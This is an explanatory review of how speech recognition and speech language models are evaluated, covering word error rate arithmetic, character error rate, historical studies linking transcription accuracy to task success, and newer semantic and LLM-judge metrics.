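# Evaluating speech systems by meaning and task success instead of word error rate

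## How speech systems work and what word error rate counts

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into text. It writes captions and dictated messages, and it supplies the words that many voice assistants and automated phone agents act on. Engineers have long compared ASR systems by word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the correct text. A system that makes 5 mistakes in 100 words has a WER of 5%.

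WER measures errors in the transcript, but the transcript is often no longer the final product. A language model may use the transcript, or the audio itself, to answer a question, update a record or call another program. The downstream task is whatever the system does with speech after recognition. Someone who asks a thermostat for less heat, for example, mostly cares whether the heating went down. Evaluators therefore increasingly check whether the system preserved the meaning, still gave the right answer and completed the task.

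### From speech to an answer

Two designs connect speech to a language model. In a cascade, an ASR system writes a transcript and the language model works from that text alone. A speech language model takes the audio directly and doesn't have to produce a transcript. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts of such a model. A speech encoder turns the sound wave into a series of vectors, an adapter converts those vectors into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model processes the result. In the generic design described in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025), the language model receives the converted speech alongside an ordinary written prompt.

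In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a cascade and a speech language model on the same written smart-home commands, then tested them on noisy recordings. In one recording, a speaker says "Heat down" over a babble of other voices. In the cascade, the ASR model Whisper transcribes this as "Feet down." The language model receives only this text and returns a command to deactivate an object called "feet". The speech language model processes the same clip and returns the correct command, to decrease the heat.

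The speech language model can also fail where the cascade succeeds. For "i would like to hear some rap music", Whisper's transcript and the cascade's command were both correct, while the speech language model asked for rock. Choi and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often each failure happens. An engineer can find the word "feet" in the cascade's transcript, but the speech language model produces no transcript to inspect or to compute WER from.

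It is unclear how much speech language models differ from cascades. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared three open speech language models with cascades that paired Whisper with the same language model each one contains, so that any difference would come from the handling of audio. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its cascade. Billa also found the literal transcript emerging in the models' internal states, which suggests that some speech language models work as cascades internally. In principle, speech language models have access to more information than cascades, since a transcript drops tone of voice and most cues about the speaker. But all three scored below the cascades in a test of emotion recognition on television dialogue.

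### Counting the edits

WER compares a reference transcript, which evaluators accept as what the speaker said, with the ASR system's transcript, which papers usually call the "hypothesis". Evaluators have to choose what the reference records. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, kept two references for 106 dictated English messages: the script that the reader meant to send, and a record of what the reader said, with repeats and self-corrections. The two differed in 85 of the messages, by 4.2% of the words. A system that writes down every stumble scores better against the record than against the script.

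To count errors, a program first has to match the words in the reference to the words in the system transcript, because a single missing word shifts everything after it. It does this by finding the smallest number of edits that turns the reference into the transcript. A substitution replaces a word, a deletion removes a reference word that the system left out, and an insertion adds an extra word that the system produced.

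The standard procedure, which Jurafsky, in *Minimum Edit Distance*, lays out in lecture slides, fills in a grid. Put the reference down the side and the system transcript across the top. Each cell D(i, j) holds the fewest edits needed to get from the first i reference words to the first j system words. The edges come free: D(i, 0) = i, because reaching an empty text from i words takes i deletions, and D(0, j) = j for the same reason in reverse. Every other cell takes the smallest of three numbers:

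- D(i−1, j) + 1, which is a deletion
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which is an insertion
- D(i−1, j−1), plus 0 if the two words match or plus 1 for a substitution

For the reference "have not changed" and the system transcript "have changed", the grid comes out like this:

| | (start) | have | changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| have | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| not | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| changed | 3 | 2 | 1 |

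The bottom right cell gives the total, one edit. To find which edit it was, the program traces back from that corner through the cells that supplied each value. It moves diagonally across the matching "changed", straight up past "not" (a deletion), and diagonally across the matching "have".

With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N words in the reference, the formula is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

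The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* gives an example from a phone call in which the speaker says "um the phone is i left the portable phone upstairs" and the system's transcript includes "i got it to the fullest i love to portable form of stores". The whole utterance has 13 words in the reference transcript. Aligning the two transcripts gives six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the word error rate is 10/13, or 76.9%.

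Scoring programs differ slightly in how they align a transcript with its reference. Sclite, a long-standing free program from the US standards agency NIST, assigns a penalty of 3 to each insertion or deletion and 4 to each substitution. Suppose the reference is "heat down" and the system transcript is "down please". With equal penalties, two substitutions tie with deleting "heat", matching "down" and inserting "please". Under sclite's penalties, the first option totals 8 and the second 6, so the program chooses the second. The penalties affect only the alignment, and each error counts once in the final tally.

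WER can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit. Substitutions and deletions each use up a reference word, so together they can never exceed N. In *BlasBench*, Raj and Conway (2026) tested ASR systems on Irish, a language missing from Whisper's language list, and one Whisper version reached a WER of 587.6%. Insertions made up 491.2 points of that, because the model produced fluent English unrelated to the recording. Raj and Conway pool their counts, dividing the total errors across all sentences by the total number of reference words. Averaging the sentence scores instead would give a two-word command as much weight as a long paragraph.

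Because WER is a single total, it also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a WER of 9% on an eleven-sentence dictation could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or ten perfect sentences and one missing.

### Counting characters instead

Character error rate (CER) is the same ratio with characters in place of words. It matters most for languages where word boundaries are unclear. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so its WER depends on how a program guesses the word boundaries. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) compares one Chinese sentence in simplified and traditional script. Without spaces, the sentence counts as a single word, and that word differs between the scripts, so WER is 100%. Three of the eight characters differ, so CER is 37.5%. Ideally both figures would be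 zero, since the two versions record the same speech, but CER comes closer.

Korean uses spaces, but the spacing rules are flexible and transcribers apply them inconsistently, as *K-Wav2vec 2.0* (2021) notes. This produces word errors that reflect no difference in the speech itself, which is why Jung and Choi (2026) report character error rate (CER) in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*. In their study, one changed character turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the "first dynasty", so a low CER does not necessarily mean a small loss of meaning.

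### When the lower score has the wrong meaning

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, ran two commercial ASR systems on a TED talk that contains the 12-word sentence "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One system dropped "not", which reversed the speaker's point, but got everything else right, for a WER of 1/12, or 8.3%. The other preserved the meaning by keeping every word but added "Uh, well," at the start, for a WER of 2/12, or 16.7%, twice as high.

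CER does not help here, since "not" has three letters and "uh well" has six. Cleaning up the text first, as many scoring programs do, does not help either. Removing "uh" leaves one error in each transcript, so a harmless filler counts as much as a reversed claim. The problem is that the formula weights every word equally. Gu and colleagues propose a score that counts only the edits that change the meaning, which gives 8.3% for the first transcript and zero for the second.

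### Noise, answers and the text baseline

Experiments that go beyond WER share a few other quantities. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) states how much stronger the speech is than the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (power of the speech / power of the noise)

A lower SNR means noisier audio. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. The "Heat down" clip had an SNR of 5 dB, so the speech was only about three times as powerful as the babble. Researchers usually mix recorded noise into clean speech at a chosen SNR. Choi and colleagues used SNRs down to 0 dB, while Jung and Choi used SNRs from 20 dB to −10 dB.

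For answers to questions, the two usual scores come from reading-comprehension tests. Exact match is the share of answers identical to an accepted answer, and *SQuAD* (2016), the English benchmark that made both scores familiar, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives credit for overlap. As *BOS Summary* (2026) writes it out, precision P is the number of shared words divided by the words in the system's answer, recall R is the number of shared words divided by the words in the accepted answer, and

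F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". The exact match score is zero. F1 ignores "the", so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and the score is 0.67. Mismatches like this largely explain why people scored only 77.0% on exact match in *SQuAD*, against 86.8% on F1. *KorQuAD1.0* (2019) scores Korean answers by overlapping characters, because grammatical elements attach to words in many forms and whole words would rarely match.

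A low answer score does not by itself show that speech was the problem, since the language model might have failed on the written question too. Researchers can check this with a text baseline, which is the same model's score when it is given the reference transcript. Jung and Choi asked a 7-billion-parameter model Korean questions about written passages. Its exact match was 72.9% with the question as text, 72.3% with Whisper's transcript of clean synthetic speech, and 45.6% with speech at −10 dB. Of the 54.4 points lost at that noise level, the model would have lost 27.1 with text anyway, and the other 27.3 came with the speech.

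Choosing a baseline takes more care for a speech language model. Cuervo and colleagues measure what they call the text–speech understanding gap against the original text model, before it was adapted to audio, because adaptation can make a model lose some of its ability with text. Comparing the adapted model's performance on speech with its performance on text would leave that loss out of the gap.

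### Why WER lasted, and its rivals

People who use WER know its faults, but it has lasted because it is repeatable and takes little work to compute. Anyone with the two texts and the same cleaning rules gets the same number, without a language model or a panel of listeners, and that number is easy to read as the rate of wrong words. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) credits its "simplicity and reproducibility". *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) still compares 86 systems on 12 datasets by WER, alongside speed. WER has also lasted because researchers have struggled to agree on a measure that works for every use, although they broadly agree that it should count "Tuesday" for more than "of", according to *Automatic Speech Recognition*.

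Evaluators sometimes choose between several kinds of measure, but more often they report them together. Edit counts are word error rate (WER), character error rate (CER) and their variants. Semantic similarity scores run both transcripts through a language model and compare its internal vectors for each, so a change of spelling should have little effect on the score. The score also depends on which model and which of its layers the evaluator picked. For judged meaning, evaluators ask people or a large language model (an LLM judge) whether two texts mean the same thing.

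Answer and task success metrics check the result instead of the transcript: whether the system gave the right answer, carried out the right command or updated the record correctly. This is the only family of metrics that treats a cascade and a speech language model alike. A question about whether the story had changed would immediately distinguish the two TED transcripts. However, Gu and colleagues object that these metrics miss an error whenever the task happens not to depend on it. The score also mixes recognition with reasoning. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, two cascades used the same ASR model and did about equally well on key entities, the names and codes that a task depends on. The cascade with GPT-5.4 as its language model still completed meaningfully more tasks than the one with the weaker GPT-5.4 mini.

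## Early comparisons of transcription accuracy with understanding

In the 1990s, most spoken language systems were cascades built for narrow tasks, such as answering questions about flights or train times. Their developers measured transcription with WER and generally expected a system that got more words right to understand more. Researchers tested this by using transcripts of varying quality for the same downstream task. Task performance often improved as WER fell, but there were some clear exceptions.

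### Sentences that fail twice

If the stages of a cascade fail independently, multiplying their success rates predicts the success rate of the whole. Rayner, Carter and colleagues tested this assumption in *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* (1994), using a system that translated spoken English requests about air travel into Swedish. They ran 1,001 new utterances through it and counted failures at four stages: transcribing the speech, analysing the English with a general grammar, analysing it with a faster specialised grammar, and producing the Swedish. Whenever transcription failed, they substituted the correct transcript and restarted the system from there.

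ASR got 789 utterances acceptably right and 212 wrong. The general grammar could analyse 89.5% of the 789 but only 63.7% of the 212, even with the corrected transcripts. The grammar was therefore about 3.5 times as likely to fail on an utterance that ASR got wrong as on one it got right.

Because the same utterances tended to fail at several stages, the whole system did better than multiplication predicts. The four stages had error rates of 21.2%, 15.9%, 10.3% and 21.8%, which gives

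1 − (0.788 × 0.841 × 0.897 × 0.782) = 53.5%

The observed error rate was 46.2%. Long sentences don't explain the gap between the predicted and observed rates, since for utterances of ten words or fewer the predicted rate was 45.1% and the observed rate was 37.8%. Rayner and colleagues thought it more likely that developers had trained and tuned the components on similar data, so an unusual sentence was hard for every component.

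This complicates any comparison between well and badly transcribed sentences. Some of the badly transcribed ones would have failed with a perfect transcript.

### Counting concepts instead of words

To compare transcription with understanding, researchers also needed a score for understanding. Boros, Eckert and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Spontaneous Speech* (1996), used concept accuracy, which applies the arithmetic of WER to pieces of meaning. For a German train timetable service, each piece is a pair such as "destination: Berlin". With S, D and I now counting substituted, deleted and inserted pairs, and N the pairs in the correct answer,

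concept accuracy = 100 × (1 − (S + D + I) / N) %

If a caller says "No, to Bonn" and the transcript reads "No, to Berlin", one of the two pieces of meaning is correct (the refusal) and the other is wrong (the destination), so concept accuracy is 50%. If the caller says "I want to go to Berlin" and the transcript reads "I wonder go to Berlin", two of the six words are wrong but the destination is still correct, so concept accuracy is 100%.

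Boros and colleagues ran one ASR system at several beam widths on 10,114 utterances from members of the public who had phoned the service. The beam width controls how many candidate transcripts the system keeps as it searches. Concept accuracy rose almost linearly with word accuracy, from 46.7% at the worst setting to 79.8% at the best. With human transcripts it was 92.8%, so the language component lost about seven points even without ASR errors.

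The linear relationship is probably due in part to the experiment's design. The number of errors was varied by changing the beam width of one ASR system, and Boros and colleagues concluded that those errors affected content words and filler words equally. Callers also said little more than three words at a time, so there were few filler words to misrecognize.

### Searching the news

From 1997 to 1999 NIST ran annual tests in which systems searched recordings of radio and television news for stories on a given topic, such as fatal air crashes. *The TREC Spoken Document Retrieval Track*, by Garofolo, Auzanne and Voorhees, describes the results. In 1998 four systems each searched the same nine sets of transcripts of 87 hours of news, one made by people and eight by ASR. They were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant stories come near the top of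 the list. Scores fell steadily as WER rose, with an average correlation of 0.87 in magnitude.

Garofolo and colleagues suspected that names account for most of what searchers look for, so they also computed a named-entity error rate, which is WER counted only over the names of people, places and organisations. Its correlation with the search scores was 0.91, compared with 0.87 for WER. That is a small difference for nine sets of transcripts, but one set suggests a reason for it. NIST had produced that set by running an ASR system at a deliberately degraded setting, which caused extra errors in longer words. The set's named-entity error rate matched its search results more closely than its WER did.

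In 1999, on 557 hours of news, WER correlated strongly with mean average precision, but the effect was small. Ten extra points of WER lowered mean average precision by only about 0.016, when the best systems scored around 0.55.

Allan, in *Perspectives on Information Retrieval and Speech*, argues that search can tolerate errors in transcripts of spoken documents because the documents repeat important words and use related ones. A news story about an earthquake uses the word several times and also mentions tremors and aftershocks, so a search system can still find the story after ASR loses a few of those words. A short spoken query lacks this repetition. Allan reviews experiments on spoken queries transcribed at different error rates. At a WER of about 33%, queries of 50 to 60 words lost 9% of their precision (the share of top results that were relevant), while queries of two to four content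 words lost 46%.

### Single calls and averages

The next large comparison used calls from 2000 and 2001, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid volunteers to plan trips by phone with competing automated systems. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002), in *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data*, compared the WER of each call with an expert's judgement of whether the caller had completed the task. On average, task completion was about nine percentage points lower for every ten-point increase in WER in 2000, and about seven points lower in 2001. The decline was roughly linear even at high error rates, where the researchers had expected a sudden collapse.

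Yet WER poorly predicted the success of individual calls. It accounted for only 12% of the variation in success between calls in 2000 and 11% in 2001, or correlations of about −0.35 and −0.33.

Averaging reconciles the two results. Suppose WER accounts for 11% of the variation between calls, and everything else, from the caller's patience to the way the system asks its questions, accounts for the other 89%. Now sort the calls by WER and average them in groups of 100. If the other influences are independent from call to call, averaging divides their variance by 100, from 89 to 0.89, and leaves the part due to WER almost untouched. WER then accounts for

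11 / (11 + 0.89) ≈ 93%

of the variation between groups, a correlation of about −0.96, although the calls themselves are the same.

Each point in a system-level correlation is one system's average over a whole test set, whereas each point in an utterance-level correlation is a single sentence. The 0.87 in the 1998 news result is a system-level correlation, not the chance that a given story with few errors is easy to find.

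Averaging only removes noise. It doesn't help much when the systems have nearly the same WER, because any other difference between them, including which words they get wrong, can then determine which one performs better.

### Better understanding from a worse transcript

Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003) reported the best-known exception in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*. Speech recognition systems of that period usually judged which word sequences were likely with a trigram model, a small language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Wang and colleagues replaced it with the same model that their system used to extract meaning from the recognised words. This model had built-in grammars for items such as dates and city names, and they trained it on about 1,700 labelled sentences, compared with 5,798 for the trigram model.

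They tested both on 469 spoken questions about air travel, first with a commercial ASR system and then with one whose sound model they had trained on air-travel recordings. A slot is a detail that the request depends on, such as the departure city. The slot error rate counts wrong, missing and extra slots, so it is the counterpart of concept accuracy. The task error rate is the share of questions that the system assigned to the wrong type of request.

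| ASR system | Language model | WER | Task errors | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Trigram | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Understanding model | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Trained on air travel | Trigram | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Trained on air travel | Understanding model | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| None (human transcript) | – | – | 2.3% | 5.1% |

With the commercial system, WER rose by almost half while both kinds of understanding error fell. Most of the extra word errors were in phrases around the slots. In one question, the understanding model turned "that flies from Memphis" into "the flights from Memphis", which did not change the request. The trigram model got that sentence right, but in another it wrote "last the airlines" for "Alaska airlines" and lost the name of the airline.

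With the better-suited ASR system, the advantage on slots shrank to 0.2 points, which is negligible on 469 sentences, though task errors were still more than 40% lower. Wang and colleagues concluded that slot errors follow WER more closely when WER is low. The same model was used for both recognition and understanding, so the transcripts contained the kinds of errors it could handle. A different understanding component might not have gained as much.

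WER can still track understanding when transcripts have similar error rates. Galibert, Camelin and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation de la qualité d'un système de reconnaissance de la parole*, compared six transcripts of French hotel-booking dialogues with WERs between 25.3% and 27.5%. For each dialogue, they ranked the transcripts by WER and by errors in the extracted concepts. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.84 across dialogues. However, all six transcripts came from one type of ASR system at different settings, much like those in the train timetable experiment, so they may have differed more in the number of errors than in the kind. The researchers also had to leave out dialogues where either measure gave all six transcripts the same score, which excludes some cases where WER could not help choose between them.

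Named-entity error rate did no better there, at 0.84 on the test data and 0.77 on the development data, where WER reached 0.85. Galibert and colleagues attribute this to the metric ignoring words that ASR inserts where nobody spoke a name. They also cite a 1999 evaluation of finding names in broadcast news, in which WER correlated strongly with the results overall, but the ASR system that led to the best result ranked fifth by WER.

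### From slots to answers

Researchers later moved from extracting slots to answering questions about a passage. *Spoken SQuAD* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) converted the passages of the SQuAD reading test to synthetic speech and transcribed the audio with a WER of 22.7%. Five reading-comprehension models answered the same written questions from the original text and from the transcripts. Average F1 fell from 74.5 on the original text to 55.4 on the transcripts, and exact match fell from 64.4% to 42.0%.

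The true loss was larger, because Li and colleagues first removed every question whose answer no longer appeared in the transcript. Errors outside the answer could still lead a model to answer incorrectly. In one passage, ASR transcribed "area" as "harry". When asked who considered Los Angeles County a separate metropolitan area, a model answered "riverside san bernardino harry", even though the transcript still contained the correct answer, the United States Census Bureau.

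Li and colleagues used a single ASR system, whereas Shon, Arora and colleagues (2022) used more than 20 in *SLUE Phase-2* and ran the transcripts through several tasks. One task was answering questions about 40-second recordings of Wikipedia articles. They again used F1, here to score how well the system's answer overlapped in time with the correct stretch of audio. Across ASR systems, the correlation between this score and the WER of the articles was −0.89 on the test set and −0.94 on the development set. The correlations were also about −0.9 for summarising TED talks and for labelling utterances in banking calls by type, such as question or apology.

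The WER of the spoken questions was only weakly related to the answer score. Errors in questions may still do harm, as they do in short search queries. The recording website may have narrowed the range of errors by advising speakers to re-record a question if an automatic check found a WER above 30%. The answer also has to come from the article, so errors there may have mattered more.

Finding the moment when a speaker says a name was another task with a weaker link to WER. The ASR systems with the lowest WER did best, but the overall correlation was not high. The correlation was much stronger within each family of ASR systems, which Shon and colleagues took as a sign that a system's architecture or training affects how accurately it times words.

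### Causes and new systems

A correlation between transcription errors and task failures does not show that the errors caused the failures. In the 1997 news searches, Garofolo and colleagues found that stories with many ASR errors were harder to find, but the same stories tended to be harder to find in the human transcripts too. They suggested that those stories used more complex language. Comparing several ASR systems on the same recordings removes this problem, but the systems still differ in more than their number of errors. To establish a cause, an experimenter has to change chosen words and keep the rest of the sentence fixed, as later studies with matched edits do.

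A correlation also does not guarantee that a new system will fall on the same line. In the DARPA trip-planning calls, the slope relating task completion to WER became about a quarter shallower in a year, which Sanders and colleagues attribute to systems getting better at completing tasks despite errors. When they picked calls so that all eight systems in the 2001 test had the same average WER, about 21%, the systems still differed in task completion. Li and colleagues raised one reading model's F1 from 50.9 to 57.6 by training it on ASR transcripts instead of clean text, while the test transcripts, and therefore the WER, stayed the same.

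Studies from 2026 found both patterns when large language models did the downstream work. In Jung and Choi's Korean study, answers got worse almost linearly as noise raised the character error rate. In *EVA-Bench*, the two cascades that shared an ASR system still differed in how many tasks they completed.

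## Scores that compare the meaning of two transcripts

Evaluators often have a reference transcript and a system transcript but no downstream task to run. Since about 2021, researchers have proposed scores that use only those two texts to estimate how much of the reference's meaning the system transcript preserves. The early scores mostly compare vectors from a language model or adjust WER so that errors on important words count more. The newest ones rely on a large language model's judgments, made either during scoring or beforehand.

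### Comparing vectors

A language model such as RoBERTa turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Kim, Arora and colleagues, in *Semantic Distance* (2021), average the token vectors of each transcript into a single vector and compare the two:

Semantic Distance = 1 − (e_ref · e_sys) / (‖e_ref‖ ‖e_sys‖)

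The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the reference and system vectors, so identical texts score 0 and higher scores are worse. If the speaker says "This is a cat", the transcripts "This is the cat" and "This is a cap" both have a WER of 25%. Their Semantic Distances are 0.0077 and 0.0157, so "This is a cap" correctly scores worse, but both scores are very small.

Averaging explains much of this. If one of n token vectors changes, the average moves by only about 1/n of that change, and for small angles the cosine distance grows with the square of the angle. Doubling the length of a sentence that has one wrong word therefore halves its WER but cuts its Semantic Distance to roughly a quarter. (This ignores the small shifts in the vectors of neighbouring words.)

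Kim and colleagues tested Semantic Distance on about 23,000 dictated utterances, which their ASR system transcribed with a WER of 7.44%. They then made two artificial sets of transcripts with the same WER, one with random wrong words and the other with mostly harmless errors, such as extra articles. A program that finds names reached an F1 of 0.747 on the ASR system's transcripts, 0.590 on those with random wrong words and 0.846 on those with mostly harmless errors. Semantic Distance ranked the three sets in the same order.

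Semantic Distance can separate errors that WER treats as equal, but the researchers had chosen those errors to raise or lower the score. When they instead made a realistic change, adding a second language model to the ASR system, both WER and Semantic Distance improved slightly, so WER alone would have picked the same system.

Aligned semantic distance compares transcripts token by token instead of averaging each sentence into one vector. It uses the same kind of grid as WER, except that pairing two tokens adds the distance between their vectors instead of 0 or 1. The score is the smallest total any alignment gives, divided by the number of tokens in the reference. In *Perceptual and Task-Oriented Assessment of a Semantic Metric for ASR Evaluation* (2023), Rugayan, Salvi and Svendsen asked 40 Norwegian speakers to rate 30 transcripts. The ratings correlated at −0.683 with the aligned score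 and −0.604 with WER.

The aligned score still doesn't account for which words a task needs. When Rugayan and colleagues replaced random words with "og" (Norwegian for "and"), the average distance rose from 0.066 to 0.080, but the F1 for finding names also rose, from 0.878 to 0.893, because few of the replaced words were names. When they replaced names first, the F1 fell to 0.704.

BERTScore, developed to grade generated text, matches each token to the most similar token anywhere in the other transcript, without aligning the two. The average of these best matches over the system transcript is the precision, the average over the reference is the recall, and the final score is usually their F1. Since a token can serve as a match more than once, repetition lowers the score only slightly. *SeMaScore* (Sasindran, Yelchuri and Prabhakar, 2024) reports that "Thank you thank thank thank lord" scores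 0.89 against "Thank you lord". Unrelated words can also score highly. "Something" scores 0.98 against "Smoking", and rescaling the score, as BERTScore's developers recommend, only lowers it to 0.86.

BERTScore can also stay high when a transcript drops a "not". In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) deleted "not" from several short messages. One deletion meant that Maya was free for lunch, and another meant that she would attend a meeting she was going to miss. BERTScore was 0.951 for the lunch error and 0.953 for the meeting error, so the more serious error scored slightly better. WER was 5.3% for both. Lu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is.

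In the Norwegian survey, the aligned score's correlation with the ratings ranged from −0.659 to −0.698, depending on which of the language model's layers supplied the vectors. Vector scores are also harder to explain than a percentage of wrong words (*Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, 2026). *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) compared many configurations on English and recommends reporting CER, with Semantic Distance as a complement.

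### Making some words cost more

*Semantic-WER* (Roy, 2021) keeps WER's three kinds of edit but weights them differently. A wrong name or sentiment word counts as a full error. Any other substitution counts as no error if the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors is above 0.6 and as a full error if it is below, so "goes" for "go" is not penalized but "rise" for "tortoise" is. Deleting an ordinary word counts as only 1/N of an error, where N is the number of words in the reference. Insertions get a similarly small weight, because Roy attributes many of them to the software that detects when someone is speaking.

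An error in a name also adds a penalty. Suppose the speaker says "I love Switzerland" and the transcript reads "I love switjerlan". One error in three words gives 1/3. The remaining 2/3 is shared between the two other words, and the score adds one of those shares:

1/3 + (2/3) / 2 = 2/3

The WER is 1/3. (Roy's printed formula leaves names out of the first term, but the published examples only work if it includes them.)

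Before Semantic-WER can be calculated, someone has to tag the names in every reference transcript. Dropping "not" from the 12-word TED sentence would count as a twelfth of an error, because "not" is neither a name nor a sentiment word, though Roy allows the evaluator to set a special weight for it. Ten people rated transcripts in which Roy had replaced or removed names, and Semantic-WER matched their ratings better than WER did. That is encouraging, but Semantic-WER was designed to penalise exactly those errors.

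*Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026) describes the Embedding Error Rate, which weights each wrong word by the distance between its vector and the correct word's vector. The metric doesn't require a list of names.

Hybrid scores combine vectors with error counts. Sasindran, Yelchuri and colleagues (2022), in *Heval*, noticed that Semantic Distance can favour an almost unreadable transcript if the keywords are right. For "I am in love with the nature in Ontario", it gives 0.12 to "m n love vid de nature n Ontario" and a worse 0.39 to "I am in love with the netuore in Ontario". Their score, H_eval, first picks out keywords, which are the words whose vectors lie closest to the vector of the whole sentence. It then simplifies to

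H_eval = (wrong keywords / keywords) × Semantic Distance + (wrong other words / all words) × (wrong other words / other words)

The unreadable transcript has all three keywords right and all six other words wrong, so it scores 0 + (6/9) × (6/6) = 0.67. The other has one keyword wrong out of three, so it scores (1/3) × 0.39 = 0.13. However, H_eval multiplies keyword errors by Semantic Distance, so it is also small when a wrong keyword barely changes the sentence vector.

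Two years later the same group replaced this with SeMaScore, which compares short segments instead of whole sentences. A segment is usually a word, but it can cover several when the ASR system splits or joins them, as in "havea" for "have a". The score is

SeMaScore = Σ αᵢ × simᵢ × (1 − MERᵢ) / Σ αᵢ

simᵢ is the cosine similarity between the two versions of segment i. MERᵢ is the match error rate, the number of wrong characters divided by the total number of wrong and matching characters. The weight αᵢ is the similarity between the segment and the whole reference, so "sandwich" should count for more than "a". Higher scores are better.

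"Smoking" transcribed as "Something" now scores 0.3 instead of 0.98. The improvement was smaller on recordings of people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to articulate. For transcripts whose meaning two language specialists judged entirely different from the reference, SeMaScore averaged 0.68, which is lower than BERTScore's 0.9 but still high for a transcript with the wrong meaning.

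### Asking a language model for a verdict

An LLM judge can apply rules that are hard to express with vectors. In *LASER*, Parulekar and Jyothi (2025) gave a judge a list of error types with Hindi examples and asked it to assign penalty points to every mismatch. An alternative spelling gets no penalty, a small grammatical slip gets 0.5 and a change of meaning gets 1. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the number of words in the reference. One Hindi transcript of a list of places had a WER of 66.7% but a perfect LASER score of 1, because the system used a different word for Russia and different spellings for New York and London.

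With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, LASER scores had a correlation of 0.94 with human scores on 172 Hindi sentences. The human scorers had the same instructions and examples as the model, so the result shows that the model can apply the rules much as people do, but not that people would have chosen those rules. Other prompts set different rules. The one in *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of speech in African languages, penalises invented facts more than omissions, because a missing word doesn't mislead the listener.

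A simpler approach is to ask the judge whether the transcript means the same as the reference. The sentence-level semantic error rate (S²ER) is the share of sentences for which it answers no:

S²ER = (1/N) × Σ (1 − zᵢ)

where N is the number of sentences and zᵢ is 1 if the judge finds the two versions of sentence i equivalent and 0 otherwise. The prompt tells the judge to focus on the speaker's intent and key entities and to ignore fillers and punctuation.

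*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples where WER is a poor guide to meaning. "Um, let's maybe just open the window?" was transcribed as "Let's open the window?", which has a WER of 42.9% but passes the semantic evaluation. "Try Qwen3-ASR to get the transcript!" was transcribed as "Try Kunthreesir to get the transcript!", which has a WER of 16.7% but fails because the name of the software is lost.

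*Interactive ASR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the score a month earlier, using a single verdict from the judge. Jiang and colleagues ask the judge six times per sentence, in three rounds that each present the two texts in both orders. A round counts as a yes only if both orders get a yes, and the sentence passes if at least two rounds count as a yes.

The later rule is much stricter on doubtful cases. If a judge accepts a transcript half the time and its answers are independent, the chance of a yes in one round is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of at least two yeses in three rounds is about 16%. This probably explains some of the difference between the starting S²ER on the GigaSpeech test set in the first paper (14.12%) and the second (21.47%), which used the same ASR model and the same judge model.

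Both groups compared the judge with people on 120 transcripts. In the later study, the judge's correlation with the average human verdict was between 0.83 and 0.90 on the three datasets, slightly higher than individual experts' correlation of 0.81 to 0.89. This is good evidence that the judge can give a sensible yes or no on a sentence. But the score doesn't show which word caused a failure, and a long sentence has more chances to fail.

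### Judging each error separately

Gu and colleagues' method, SMART, locates the errors first. A program aligns the two transcripts character by character and splits them wherever both reach the start of a word. Words that one transcript splits or merges therefore stay in one pair, such as "sandwich" and "sand wich". If one side of a pair is empty, the program joins that pair to the next one. In the TED sentence, the judge would compare "not changed" with "changed" instead of "not" with nothing.

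For every pair that differs, the judge sees the ten reference utterances before and after, and fills in a form. The form covers whether the alignment makes sense, how the meaning changed, and whether a reader could still recover the intended meaning from the context. Fixed rules turn the completed form into a label, consequential or inconsequential. The main version of the Semantic Impact Error Rate (SIER) is then

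SIER = edits inside consequential segments / words in the reference

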